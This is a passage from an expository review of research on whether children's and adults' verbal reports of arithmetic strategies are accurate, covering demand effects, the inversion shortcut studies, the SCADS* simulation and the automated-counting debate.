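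The effects of describing a solution may also last beyond the problem. Jay (2012), in *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, gave 99 fourteen-year-olds the same kind of test twice, a week apart. Forty-one of them reported aloud both during and after each problem, while the other 58 wrote down their answers and explanations. The two groups used a different mix of strategies in the first session, and their choices also changed differently from the first session to the second. Because the second group also had to explain their answers, the comparison does not show what either group would have done if they had not been asked to explain. If reporting can affect strategies a week later, children who report first and work silently later do not provide a clean baseline. Repeated questioning may also cause some of the development recorded in studies that follow children's strategies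 over weeks.

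## Adults' reports and the influence of instructions

The accuracy of adults' strategy reports bears on the more basic question of whether adults work out simple sums at all. In 1991 Geary and Wiley cited eight papers that assumed people retrieve all such answers from memory by the end of elementary school, but hardly any research that had tested this in adults. If adults always retrieve the answers, the problem-size effect must come from memory. People might answer 9 + 6 more slowly than 3 + 4 because they have practised it less, or because its answer lies further into a memorized table of sums.

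### Retrieval on 71% of sums

In 1996 LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz tested the assumption by asking adults how they had solved each problem in a set of single-digit additions. They classed an answer as retrieval if the person said they had remembered it. Adults reported retrieval on about 71% of trials and a procedure on the rest.

They used procedures mostly on sums above 10, and LeFevre and colleagues argued that this is the main reason adults are slower on larger problems. Geary and Wiley's average times show how the choice of strategy could have that effect. Their students took 833 ms to retrieve an answer and 1,189 ms to reach one by decomposition. Suppose a group of adults always takes exactly those times, whatever the numbers, but uses decomposition on 10% of small sums and 45% of large ones. Their average times are

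small sums: 0.90 × 833 + 0.10 × 1,189 ≈ 869 ms

large sums: 0.55 × 833 + 0.45 × 1,189 ≈ 993 ms

Large sums take about 125 ms longer, although neither strategy is any slower on them.

LeFevre and colleagues claimed only that procedures explain most of the effect. Their claim is consistent with the small slope on Geary and Wiley's retrieval trials, which could mean that participants who reported retrieval were sometimes counting very fast.

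The argument depends on the reports, though, and biased reports could produce the same result. Suppose adults retrieve every answer. Small sums always take 800 ms. Large sums take 800 ms on six trials out of ten and 1,300 ms on the other four, for an average of 1,000 ms. If people assume that they must have worked out any answer that took more than a second, they will report a procedure on those four trials. The trials still reported as retrieval then average 800 ms for both small and large sums, so procedures would seem to cause the whole problem-size effect even though nobody used one.

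The trials on which Geary and Wiley's students reported counting are hard to explain this way, because response times rose by a plausible amount for each extra count. Reports of decomposition, which were slightly more common than reports of counting, are harder to check. Turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5 takes the same steps as turning 9 + 3 into 10 + 2, so there is no count to compare with the times.

LeFevre and colleagues published a companion study of multiplication the same year, in which adults again reported a mixture of retrieval and procedures such as repeated addition.

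Most later studies of addition found that adults use procedures on a sizeable minority of trials. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, lists six studies, including the one by LeFevre and colleagues, with rates from 21% to 34%. But Geary and Wiley's students had reported procedures on only 12% of trials, even though the problems included no ties, which people usually retrieve. The instructions encouraged the students to use whatever strategy made it easiest to get the answer. Differences in students and problems could explain the gap between 12% and 34%, but so could differences in instructions.

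### Changing the instructions

Kirk and Ashcraft took up that possibility in 2001. They repeated LeFevre and colleagues' method, but worded the instructions to favor retrieval for some participants and procedures for others. Another group solved the problems without reporting their strategies. The instructions influenced how often people said they had retrieved the answer. A later study, *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, found that strategy ratings predicted performance better than any other measure, but it warns that instructions can bias reports toward or away from retrieval, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.

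Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning that participants respond to what they think the experimenter wants. The instructions might have changed only what people said, making the reports inaccurate, or they might also have changed how people added, which would be a form of reactivity. Both would produce the same change in reported retrieval, so researchers need response times to tell them apart.

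In an invented example, retrieval always takes 800 ms and procedures always take 1,300 ms. Under neutral instructions, people retrieve 80% of the answers and report this correctly. Instructions that favor procedures lower reported retrieval to 60%, and instructions that favor retrieval raise it to 95%.

| Instructions, and what they changed | All trials | Trials reported as retrieval | Trials reported as procedures |
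|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 900 ms | 800 ms | 1,300 ms |
| Favor procedures, only reports change | 900 ms | 800 ms | 1,050 ms |
| Favor procedures, strategies change | 1,000 ms | 800 ms | 1,300 ms |
| Favor retrieval, only reports change | 900 ms | 879 ms | 1,300 ms |
| Favor retrieval, strategies change | 825 ms | 800 ms | 1,300 ms |

If only the reports change, the average over all trials stays at 900 ms, because people still solve the problems the same way. But false reports change the averages for the separate strategies. When people report some of their retrievals as procedures, those quick trials lower the "procedure" average from 1,300 to 1,050 ms. When they report procedures as retrieval, the slow trials raise the "retrieval" average. If people really change strategy, the overall average changes and the average for each strategy stays the same.

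The overall average is the safer guide because it doesn't depend on the reports. The averages for each strategy could mislead if people misdescribed some kinds of trials more than others. Someone who relabels only their slowest retrievals, at 1,200 ms each, would hardly lower the "procedure" average. The same bias could have produced LeFevre and colleagues' result.

A slower overall average could also mean that the instructions made people more careful without changing how they added. The problem-size effect can help distinguish these explanations. People who only pause before answering should take about as much extra time on 3 + 2 as on 9 + 6, whereas people who have begun to use procedures should slow down mainly on the sums they can't easily remember, which are mostly the large ones.

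The silent group shows which instructions, if any, leave people adding at their usual speed. If people told about procedures are slower than the silent group and people told about retrieval are not, the slowing probably came from mentioning procedures rather than from reporting itself. As with Robinson's third graders, similar averages would not prove that the silent group used the same strategies.

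Some trials may fit more than one description. Geary and Wiley note that a person may retrieve an answer and then use a procedure to check it. Someone who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15, isn't quite sure, and confirms it by adding 5 to 10 could truthfully say "I remembered" or "I worked it out". Instructions that mention only one of these could change what the person reports without changing the strategy they use.

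### Adults who can remember but often don't

Many adults seem to have some choice in how they solve a problem like 6 + 9, even after years of practice, so a few words from an experimenter might change their strategy. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* compared trials on which adults could choose their strategy with trials on which they could not. One group, the "perfectionists", retrieved far fewer correct answers when they were free to choose, so they could evidently remember many of the answers that they normally worked out. Another group, the "not-so-good retrievers", retrieved fewer correct answers than the other participants in both conditions.

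Geary and Wiley describe a mechanism from Siegler's theory that would explain the perfectionists. People give a remembered answer only if their confidence in it exceeds an internal standard, called the confidence criterion. Two people with equally good memories can therefore differ greatly in how often they retrieve answers, because one requires more confidence than the other.

Instructions could easily change that standard. An adult who hears that accuracy matters, or that people solve these problems in many interesting ways, may become less willing to trust the first number that comes to mind. On this account, LeFevre and colleagues' 71% depended both on how well participants remembered sums and on how sure they wanted to be before answering.

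A person who truthfully reports counting may still have remembered the answer. Reports can also be accurate even when they show a demand effect. Kirk and Ashcraft's instructions may have persuaded some people to retrieve answers less often, and those people may then have accurately described what they did.

### Less fluent adults changed the most

In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is* (2003), Smith-Chant and LeFevre gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems, once with instructions to be fast and once with instructions to be accurate. Half of the adults also described how they had solved the problems. The design therefore tests the effects of both the request for a report and the emphasis on speed or accuracy.

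The effect of reporting depended on arithmetic fluency, which is how quickly and accurately a person does basic arithmetic. Adults with low fluency were slower and more accurate when they had to describe their solutions. Adults with average or high fluency performed the same whether or not they reported.

At least among the less fluent adults, the request for reports changed what people did. Their response times and accuracy changed, which could not have happened if they had only described their solutions differently afterwards. The results are closer to those from Russo and colleagues' gambling task, where talking made students slower and more accurate, than to those from their long additions. Less fluent adults may likewise have taken more care because they would have to explain their solutions.

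The less fluent adults may have taken greater care by replacing uncertain retrieval with a procedure such as repeated addition, or by retrieving an answer as usual and then checking it. Geary and Wiley note that procedures take longer than retrieval but are more accurate if a person carries them out correctly. Their own students made more errors when counting, but people tend to use counting for the sums they know least well. Using a procedure or checking a retrieved answer would make the adults slower and more accurate, so the speed and error results don't show how much their retrieval rate changed.

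The less fluent adults also responded more strongly than the others to instructions to hurry or take care, but only when they were reporting their strategies rather than working silently. Researchers therefore can't easily subtract a demand effect from the results as a fixed amount, because its size depends on who is answering, whether they expect to explain themselves and what else the experimenter has stressed.

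If about a third of the 64 adults had low fluency, the main comparison is between only about 11 who reported their strategies and 11 who didn't. The lack of an effect among the more fluent adults is no more certain, because their groups were also small enough that a modest slowing could go undetected.

Even so, the result affects how far percentages like LeFevre and colleagues' 71% generalize. Suppose a third of a sample has low fluency and reporting lowers their retrieval rate from 70% to 55%, while everyone else's rate stays the same. The sample's average falls by only 5 points, but the difference between the less fluent adults and the rest grows by 15. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* raises the same concern about studies that compare groups while collecting strategy reports. Its participants were relatively high performers, so their reports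 may have worked better than those of less skilled adults would.

Comparisons between countries could have this problem too. Asian university students outperform North American students in simple arithmetic, and research cited by Metcalfe attributes part of this advantage to the North Americans' greater use of procedures. If asking for reports pushes less fluent adults toward procedures, studies that rely on reports may exaggerate the difference in procedure use.

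### Reports under time pressure

One complaint about strategy reports, as Metcalfe sums it up, is that they are "more like opinions than objective measures". Adults might generally see themselves as people who remember sums or people who count, and repeat that view after each trial. If so, their reports shouldn't change much when the experimenter makes one strategy harder to use.

In 2002 Campbell and Austin set a deadline for each answer, which made procedures harder to use. Time pressure raised the share of simple additions that adults said they had retrieved, most of all on large problems. This is what should happen if the reports are accurate. For example, if adults use procedures on 10% of small sums and 45% of large ones, and a deadline prevents half of those uses, retrieval rises by 5 percentage points on small sums and by 22.5 on large ones.

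That counts against the idea that people merely repeat an opinion about themselves, but it doesn't rule out that they infer the strategy from their speed. A deadline makes people answer faster, and someone who believes that quick answers come from memory will then report more retrieval. Answers to large sums can speed up the most because they are normally slow. People can also infer from a deadline that the experimenter expects answers they can give at once.

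Errors would be of limited help in separating these explanations. An adult who stops using a reliable procedure and relies on an uncertain memory instead should make more mistakes, particularly on large sums. But so should an adult who rushes through the same procedure, and the wrong answers are often similar.

Metcalfe's own experiments changed how often people reported retrieval without hinting at it. Adults report using procedures more often when a sum is written in words, as in "four + eight", than when it is written in digits. Metcalfe suspected that sums in words look unfamiliar, which discourages people from trying to remember the answer. Sixty students practised additions that used only some of the number words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine". They then solved new sums, some made up of practised words ("four + six") and some of unpractised ones ("two + eight").

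The students reported more retrieval on the new sums made up of practised words, although they had not practised the sums themselves. The result was similar in a second experiment, where students practised choosing the larger of two numbers instead of adding them. A demand effect is unlikely, because the same students solved both kinds of sum under the same instructions and were asked the same question after each. They would have had to guess which words the experimenter expected to help. But practice could have made them read the practised words faster, so they might have mistaken a quick answer for a remembered one.

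Making the task harder in another way tests that explanation better. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a published lecture, describes experiments in which people judged sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 true or false. In some conditions they also did a second task or kept repeating something aloud, which makes silent counting difficult. Fewer people reported counting in those conditions, and more reported retrieval. The results were very similar whether people described their strategies after each trial or only at the end of the session.

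Adding while doing a second task feels harder, so people who judged by effort, and associated effort with counting, would probably have reported more counting. Reported counting fell, which suggests that people had some knowledge of what they had stopped doing. They could still have inferred this, since it's fairly obvious that one can't easily count "8, 9, 10, 11" while saying something else. Nisbett and Wilson would expect an onlooker who knew about the second task to make the same guess.

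### When percentages agree

Researchers sometimes treat strategy percentages that match those of earlier studies as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. *Give or Take* (Ayala-Cuesta, Castro and Macizo, 2025) examined whether sentences about gaining or losing something affect the addition or subtraction that follows. Fifty students at the University of Granada each solved 400 problems, such as 61 + 5 and 97 − 5, and after each problem pressed a key to report whether they had retrieved the answer, counted, transformed the problem or done something else.

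Participants in Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues' study reported retrieval on about 63% of the problems. The researchers compared this with 71% for single-digit problems in LeFevre and colleagues' study and 57% for two-digit sums in Lemaire and Arnaud's. They took the agreement as reassurance that putting a sentence before each problem had not changed how people did the arithmetic. The agreement is weak support for that claim, and for the broader claim that the reports were accurate.

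The overall percentage of retrieval reports can be correct even when many individual reports are wrong. Suppose people retrieve 63 of 100 answers, use a procedure for the other 37, and report retrieval exactly 63 times. If they assign those reports to trials at random, they will be right about 53% of the time (0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.37). In the worst case, they would be wrong about all 37 procedure trials and 37 of the retrieval trials, leaving only 26 correct reports.

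If Kirk and Ashcraft were right that instructions influence the reports, the studies may agree partly because their instructions were similar. The Granada students read an explanation of the four strategies before they began, with 2 + 4 as the example for retrieval, counting and transformation. Many researchers offer a similar list. Metcalfe's students, for example, chose from "remember", "count", "transform" and "other". The Granada study also had no silent group.

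The comparison was also a weak test, because any figure from 57% to 71% would have fallen between the two earlier results. And it isn't clear that "retrieval" meant the same thing in each study. Many adults have learned that 6 + 5 is 11, but few can have memorized 61 + 5 = 66. A student is more likely to remember that 1 + 5 is 6 and keep the 60. Some would call that remembering and others transforming the problem, so similar percentages could reflect different mental work.

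Sorting the response times by reported strategy would have been a more direct check, but Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues' procedure was not designed for it. Each problem stayed on the screen for one second before two possible answers replaced it, and the students took about 0.9 seconds on average to choose between them. They could have done much of the arithmetic before the answers appeared. At 0.4 seconds a count, a student who solved 61 + 2 by counting "62, 63" would have finished within the first second and could then have chosen 63 as quickly as a student who had remembered it.

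## Children who used a shortcut before they could report it

Some of the clearest misreports come from children who have just begun to add in a new way. Siegler and Eric Jenkins picked four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy, which is to count up from the larger number. They gave the children seven sums a day for about 30 sessions and asked after each sum how they had solved it. They used video recordings to find the exact trial on which a child first used the strategy. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some in the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some noticed that their method was new and more efficient. Others didn't notice, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

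The mistake is surprising because a child who has just said "5, 6, 7" aloud for 2 + 5 meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions for an accurate report. Perhaps these children described how they usually added rather than what they had just done. To catch the same mistake in a child who works silently, researchers need problems on which the old and new strategies take very different amounts of time.

### Problems that need no calculation

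In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) used problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5. The answer is always A, because adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing. Psychologists call this principle inversion. A child who sees it can take a shortcut and say "18" without calculating, while a child who counts up five and back down five needs 4 seconds at 0.4 seconds a count, plus the time to read the problem and speak.

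*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the experiment, in which German second graders solved problems once a week for eight weeks and explained each answer straight afterwards. Of the 39 children tested, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session, and Siegler and Stern randomly assigned these 31 to two conditions. In four of the later sessions, children in the blocked condition solved 20 inversion problems, while children in the mixed condition solved 10 inversion problems and 10 standard ones, such as 18 + 5 − 7, where the shortcut does not work. In sessions 1, 5 and 7, all the children solved 10 problems of each type. The last session tested whether they would extend the shortcut to similar-looking problems.

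The researchers classified each trial by the time it took, what the child visibly did and what the child said:

| Category | Time | Behavior | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 s or more | Signs of calculating | Added and subtracted all three numbers |
| Negation | No set limit | Added the first two numbers | Did not mention subtracting the third |
| Shortcut | Within 4 s | No sign of calculating | Did not add or subtract |
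| Unreported shortcut | Within 4 s | No sign of calculating | Calculated the answer |
| Late shortcut | More than 4 s | Usually began adding, then stopped | Used the shortcut |

In negation, a child typically counts up on their fingers, then puts all the fingers down at once and says "18". Siegler and Stern call the unreported shortcut "unconscious", but they observed only a fast answer and a report of calculating. A child who showed no sign of calculating, took 6 seconds and claimed to have added and subtracted fits none of the categories. The gap between 4 and 8 seconds helps to avoid classifying slightly quick calculation as a shortcut.

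### From 12 seconds to under 3

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Their response times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unreported use and under 3 seconds on the trial with that use.

The second figure is low partly because only answers within 4 seconds could count as unreported shortcuts. The 12 seconds on the problem before is more informative, because children who had gradually become fast at adding and subtracting should have been taking perhaps 5 or 6 seconds just before they crossed the limit. Children who had just needed 12 seconds for one problem are also unlikely to have retrieved both steps of the next one from memory (18 + 5 = 23 and 23 − 5 = 18).

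The drop in times also suggests that these children did not infer their strategy from how long they took, as some suspect people do. A child who did that would be unlikely to report doing the whole calculation after answering four times as fast as before. More likely, these children described the method they had been using on earlier problems, which is the kind of error Nisbett and Wilson had in mind. So a report of working out an answer is not always more reliable than a report of remembering it.

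In the blocked condition, children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole. In that condition, 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it.

Careless reporting might also make children seem to use a shortcut before they can report it. Suppose a child who has discovered the shortcut uses it every time but describes it correctly on only one trial in ten, at random. Nine out of ten such children would not report the shortcut the first time they used it, and every trial from the discovery until the first correct report would count as an unreported use. But only 41% of them would report it within five trials (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and after the first correct report, their reports would still be wrong nine times in ten. In Siegler and Stern's study,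 by contrast, children's reports went from mostly wrong to mostly right within a few trials, and the children kept reporting the shortcut for the rest of the session.

The blocked condition had only about 15 children, and about 12 of them (80%) reported the shortcut within five trials. The lag between using the shortcut and reporting it was longer in the mixed condition.

Children could describe the shortcut accurately without using it consistently or understanding when it was valid. A week later, most had gone back to calculating, and fewer than 35% used the shortcut on each of the first four trials, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of that session. In the final session, children from the blocked condition applied it more often to new problems, both where it works, as in A − B + B, and where it doesn't, as in A + B + B.

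### When a strategy becomes reportable

Siegler and Roberto Araya later built a computer simulation of these findings, called SCADS*. It starts out able to add and subtract, and with the knowledge that any number minus itself is zero. As Siegler explains, it can describe a strategy only when

number of uses × mean time per use > threshold

The product on the left is simply the total time spent on the strategy so far. With an invented threshold of 9 seconds, a calculation that takes 12 seconds and a shortcut that takes 2.5 seconds compare like this:

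| Number of uses | Total time calculating | Total time using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 s, reportable | 2.5 s |
| 2 | 24 s, reportable | 5 s |
| 3 | 36 s, reportable | 7.5 s |
| 4 | 48 s, reportable | 10 s, reportable |

A child can report the calculation from its first use, but the shortcut only from its fourth. In the mixed condition, those four uses would be spread over more trials, because the shortcut does not work on half of the problems.

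Siegler and Araya ran the simulation 50 times with randomly varied settings. The shortcut emerged on every run, and 81% of runs included unreported uses of it. These unreported uses made up 60% of the three trials before the first reported shortcut and 7% of trials overall, not far from the children's 80% and 9%. On 30% of runs, though, no unreported use came before the first reported one, which was true of only about 10% of the children.

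Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to reproduce this experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem. Siegler claims only that the simulation's mechanisms are sufficient to produce many aspects of what the children did. It is also unclear whether the rule should include time. Calculation is slower than the shortcut, but it is also far more familiar to second graders, who have been adding and subtracting for a year or more. Under a rule based only on the number of uses, children could also report calculation but not the new shortcut.

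Negation is somewhat better evidence that time plays a role. Most children started using this slow strategy during the study, and they showed no comparable lag in reporting it. But the researchers identified negation partly from what the children said, so they might have missed cases where a child used it without being able to say so. A more direct test would slow down the shortcut, for example by using numbers so long that children need 5 seconds to see that two are the same. With a threshold of 9 seconds, children should then be able to report the shortcut on its second use instead of its fourth.

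Schneider and Stern (2009), in *A Knowledge Integration Perspective*, interpret the 1998 results differently. They suggest that using the shortcut occasionally, using it consistently and being able to describe it each reflect a different piece of knowledge. On that view, a child must learn something more before they can report the shortcut, while in the simulation continued use is enough.

The threshold also doesn't explain why the children said they had calculated the answer. A child whose strategy is still too new to describe might say "I don't know how I did it", but that newness doesn't explain why the child would describe a different strategy.

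### Whether "I added them" was partly true

One answer is that the children really had started to add. Building the simulation changed Siegler's view of how many strategies there were. The simulation produces all five patterns of behavior in the table of categories using only two strategies, calculation and the shortcut. The other three patterns arise when the shortcut interrupts a calculation.

On 18 + 5 − 5, a child who stops calculating after reaching 23 looks like they are using negation. A child who stops while still counting "19, 20, 21" looks like they are using a late shortcut. A child who stops even earlier may answer within 4 seconds and show no sign of having calculated. For instance, a child might silently count "19, 20", notice the two fives and say "18". At 0.4 seconds a count, the abandoned addition would take less than a second. If the child then said "I added them", that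 would describe how they began but not how they got the answer.

The same article describes unreported shortcuts that involve no addition. In that description, the simulation compares the last two numbers before doing any arithmetic, answers "18" if they are equal, and cannot report the shortcut because it has not yet used it enough. A child who worked this way and said "I added them" would be wrong.

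Response times could help decide between the two accounts, but not easily. If children started adding but stopped partway on the unreported trials, those trials should be a little slower than the reported ones that followed. But children would probably get faster at the shortcut with practice anyway, so a small difference would fit both accounts. The rules for classifying trials do not help either, because an observer cannot distinguish a silent, half-finished addition from no addition at all.

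### Saying what the teacher would expect

The children may also have known what they had done but said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. *Inversion Use Among Students in Grades 2* (Watchorn, 2007) discusses the idea that young children treat school arithmetic as finding the right procedure and do not look for underlying concepts. A seven-year-old who thinks this way might feel that answering "18" without working anything out was a kind of cheating, and say "I added them" to be safe.

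*Unconscious Insights* argues that the children's early reports could not be due to a lack of words, because most of them described the shortcut within five trials. This is convincing about vocabulary but does less to rule out reluctance, since a child might need a few trials to be sure that the shortcut always works and that nobody minds. Reluctance could also explain the shorter lag in the blocked condition, because a child who sees a dozen problems in a row with the same shortcut may well conclude that the experimenter intended it.

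The mix of problems also affects how often children use the shortcut. Watchorn cites a study by Stern in which children under ten were more likely to use it when they received only inversion problems (61%) than when standard problems were mixed in (30%). The usual explanation is that the shortcut competes with the habit of calculating from left to right. But standard problems also remind children that the task is to calculate, which might make them less willing to admit to a shortcut.

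If children hide the shortcut because they think it isn't allowed, they should start reporting it once an adult shows that it is. Robinson and Dubé (2012), in *Children's Use of Arithmetic Shortcuts*, demonstrated several ways of solving such problems to children in grades 2 to 4. Shortcut use then rose, particularly among children who preferred shortcuts to working from left to right. Attitudes therefore seem to matter, but the demonstration may have taught some children the shortcut as well as permitting it. To separate these effects, researchers could look at children who were already answering in under 4 seconds while saying that they had calculated. If their reports changed straight after the demonstration but their times did not, they had probably known the shortcut all along.

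Watchorn's own test detects the shortcut without relying on what children say. The 201 children in grades 2 to 4 had at most 15 seconds for each problem, and some problems were nearly impossible to calculate in that time. A child who gets the hard inversion problems right but fails on equally hard standard ones has probably used the shortcut. The test removes the motive to please the experimenter, but it doesn't show when a child discovers the shortcut.

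### Adults who sped up without reporting a shortcut

Eaves, Gilmore and Attridge (2020), in *Investigating the role of attention in the identification of associativity shortcuts*, looked for that moment in adults, using problems with a less obvious shortcut. In 43 + 38 − 35, working out 38 − 35 first and adding the 3 to 43 is easier. In 58 + 23 − 35, subtracting first helps little. The two types of problem were about equally hard for someone working from left to right, so a person who became much faster on the first type alone had probably found the shortcut. A computer program compared the times after every trial and marked the point where the person became reliably faster, by at least 20%, on problems with a useful shortcut. Participants described their strategies only at the end.

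In the first of two experiments, with 108 adults in each, 61 people showed this speed-up and reported the shortcut. Another 15 showed the speed-up without reporting the shortcut, as did 13 people in the second experiment. By Siegler and Stern's reasoning, these 28 adults might have used the shortcut without knowing it. Eaves and colleagues treated them as false alarms. They acknowledged that unconscious use was possible, but thought people might have become faster on those problems without changing strategy. They trusted the reports over the times because participants with the same mismatch in a pilot study had described their strategies clearly, in detail and with certainty.

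Certainty is a poor reason to trust a report, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers illustrate, but the pilot study provides a better one. The experimenter asked twenty participants to work from left to right until told to switch to the shortcut, and the program marked a switch for three of them before that. If those three were following instructions, response times can fall enough to trigger the measure without any shortcut. Eaves and colleagues made the criteria stricter after the pilot, but a 20% difference is still much weaker evidence of a new strategy than a drop from 12 seconds to 3. Adults who used the shortcut on only a few problems could also have forgotten it by the end.

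The experiments also tested how the simulation explains discovery. In SCADS*, a child finds the inversion shortcut by shifting attention to the two numbers on the right. Eaves and colleagues tried to cause this shift by showing the right-hand pair a quarter of a second before the rest of the problem and, in the second experiment, by also printing the pair closer together. Neither change affected how many people found the shortcut. Watchorn similarly found no direct link between children's attentional skills and their use of inversion. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* proposes instead that, in early addition, children reconstruct what a teacher shows them and then infer better methods under pressure to perform well. The reporting threshold could be right even if the simulation is wrong about how children find new strategies.

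Eaves and colleagues waited until the end to ask about strategies because they worried that repeated questions would hint at a better method. Siegler and Stern asked after every problem. Siegler considers this harmless and cites his study with Jenkins as evidence that such questions do not influence the strategies of children as young as five. But if the questions do make children think about their methods, they could help children discover the shortcut and describe it sooner. A lag of five trials or fewer would then be typical only of children who have to explain every answer, and a child in an ordinary lesson might use a shortcut for much longer before being able to report it.

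## Fast counting that adults may report as remembering

Siegler and Stern's second graders could usually describe their shortcut after a few uses, but Barrouillet and Thevenot propose that most adults add small numbers by a procedure, called automated counting, that they cannot describe even after years of practice. In their account, an adult who answers 5 to 3 + 2 has counted, in steps of a few hundredths of a second, but sincerely says "I remembered". If automated counting exists, many of the retrieval reports in studies like LeFevre and colleagues' are wrong, and better questioning would not correct them because the participants noticed nothing else to report.

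### Steps of 20 to 50 milliseconds

Barrouillet and Thevenot's evidence came from timing 91 French students on the 16 addition problems with numbers from 1 to 4. Excluding ties such as 2 + 2, response times rose by 20 ms for each unit in the sum. Groen and Parkman had attributed a similar slope in adults to occasional slow counting from the larger number. That explanation fitted these data less well, because response times correlated less strongly with the smaller number (.67) than with the sum (.89).

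Barrouillet and Thevenot answered the old objection that 20 ms is too short for a count by arguing that the steps need not be words, even silent ones. People can run through a list they have just memorized at about 40 ms per item, so they might move even faster through a number sequence they have known since childhood.

The theory allows that some people do not count. For 15 of the 91 students, response times barely changed with the size of either number, which is the pattern retrieval should produce. These students were also the fastest, averaging 629 ms, compared with 761 ms for the 44 students whose times rose with both numbers.

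Nobody had asked these students how they added, so some might have known they were counting. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore also collected reports. Ninety students in Geneva solved all 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, six times each, and a week later solved each sum once more and described how. The researchers then selected 51 students who had reported retrieval on all 12 of the non-tie sums with numbers up to 4, and on at least 90% of all sums up to 10. They analysed only the sums that each of these students had reported retrieving.

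| Sums up to 10 | Example | Slope per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, no ties | 4 + 3 | 47 ms |
| Ties | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |
| 1 and a number above 4 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums with a number above 4 | 6 + 3 | −5 ms (no reliable slope) |

The 47 ms slope can be turned into predicted times with a formula like the one for children's counting:

RT = a + 47 × (sum)

The students took 720 ms on 2 + 1. Three steps account for 141 ms of that, which leaves a = 579 ms for reading the digits and speaking. For 4 + 3, which needs seven steps, the formula gives 579 + 7 × 47 = 908 ms. The students took 918 ms on 4 + 3 and 907 ms on 3 + 4. The slope was calculated from these same sums, so the close match shows only that a straight line describes the times well.

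The slope appears on sums such as 2 + 1 and 4 + 3, where response times varied most. This is a puzzle for retrieval theories because adults have practised these sums since early childhood. If slow answers came from weak memories, the times should vary least on them.

Occasional slow counting does not easily explain the 198 ms difference either. A student who counts up from the larger number needs one count for 2 + 1 and three for 4 + 3. At 400 ms a count, the two extra counts would have to occur on about 25% of trials to produce the difference (0.25 × 800 = 200), yet these students reported remembering the answer to every one of these sums.

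### How people could count without noticing

Uittenhove and colleagues propose a mechanism, which they call speculative. An adult who sees 3 + 2 first represents the 3 as three separate items, like three dots. A mental rule then assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to these items in order. Attention moves to the second number, which is represented as two more items, and the rule assigns them 4 and 5. When no items are left, the last number is the answer. The process takes five steps, so the time depends on the sum rather than on the smaller number, as it does in the min strategy.

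The limit of 4 comes from attention. An influential estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan is that people can hold about four items in the focus of attention at once. This may also be why they can see at a glance that there are three dots on a card but have to count seven. An adult can still solve 4 + 3 by fast counting, because they no longer need the 4 once they have numbered its items. But five items don't fit, so the adult has to retrieve the answer to 5 + 2 or find it some other way.

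Uittenhove and colleagues use Soar, a computer model of thinking described by Allen Newell, to explain why people would not notice this fast counting. In Soar, a series of elementary steps can run to the end automatically, and the person becomes aware only of the result. Newell applied this idea to a task in which people see a few digits and then judge whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit adds about 40 ms to the response time, as if people checked the digits one by one, but according to Newell they are unaware of checking.

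This is nearly the reverse of the rule in Siegler and Araya's simulation, where a child can report a strategy after spending enough total time on it. Five steps of 47 ms take 235 ms, so with the invented 9-second threshold from the earlier example, an adult could report automated counting after about 40 uses. Siegler and Araya were modelling newly discovered strategies, and Uittenhove and colleagues a very old one, so both could be right. But practice would then have to make a strategy easier to report at first and impossible to report later.

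Even if the theory is correct, the students' reports may not have been false. The instructions described retrieval as remembering an answer "that comes spontaneously to your mind". A student who had counted without noticing would experience 5 as coming to mind in this way. The report would describe the experience accurately and be wrong only about what produced it. Under Ericsson and Simon's conditions, the student could be expected to report only the experience.

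Uittenhove and colleagues also relied on the reports selectively. They used them to exclude students who knew they had counted, then argued that the remaining reports of retrieval were mistaken. This is consistent with their theory that people notice slow counting but not fast counting. However, their case for unnoticed counting depends on students having reported all the counting they did notice.

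### Chen and Campbell's objections

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the published figures and rejected the theory. One reason was that they found it odd for adults to have automated counting from 1, since children generally replace that method with the min strategy and go on to practise that instead.

They also found sums that don't fit the formula above, which predicts 814 ms for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because each needs five steps. The 51 students took 795 ms to add 1 and 4, in either order, but 843 ms to add 2 and 3. The 48 ms difference is about the time of one step. It was only just statistically significant, and Chen and Campbell had to take the margin of error from the full sample of 90. But the full sample showed a larger difference of 68 ms, and across all 12 sums, those containing a 1 were about 51 ms faster than their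 totals predicted.

The boundary at 4 faces a more damaging objection. When Chen and Campbell set aside sums with a 1 and regrouped the rest, response times rose by 45 ms per unit in an almost perfect line from totals of 5 to totals of 8, even though 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 contain numbers too large for automated counting. Only the times for totals of 9 and 10 fell below the line. Chen and Campbell suggest that adults know sums to 10 especially well because they use them to work out larger sums, and that sums to 9 may benefit from being close to 10.

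The averages Uittenhove and colleagues published for all 90 students help show how the same data could support both sides. The table leaves out ties and sums with a 1, and combines the two orders of each sum.

| Total | Both numbers 4 or less | One number above 4 | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 886 ms | – | 886 ms |
| 6 | 919 ms | – | 919 ms |
| 7 | 1,064 ms | 959 ms | 1,011 ms |
| 8 | – | 1,035 ms | 1,035 ms |
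| 9 | – | 1,011 ms | 1,011 ms |
| 10 | – | 997 ms | 997 ms |

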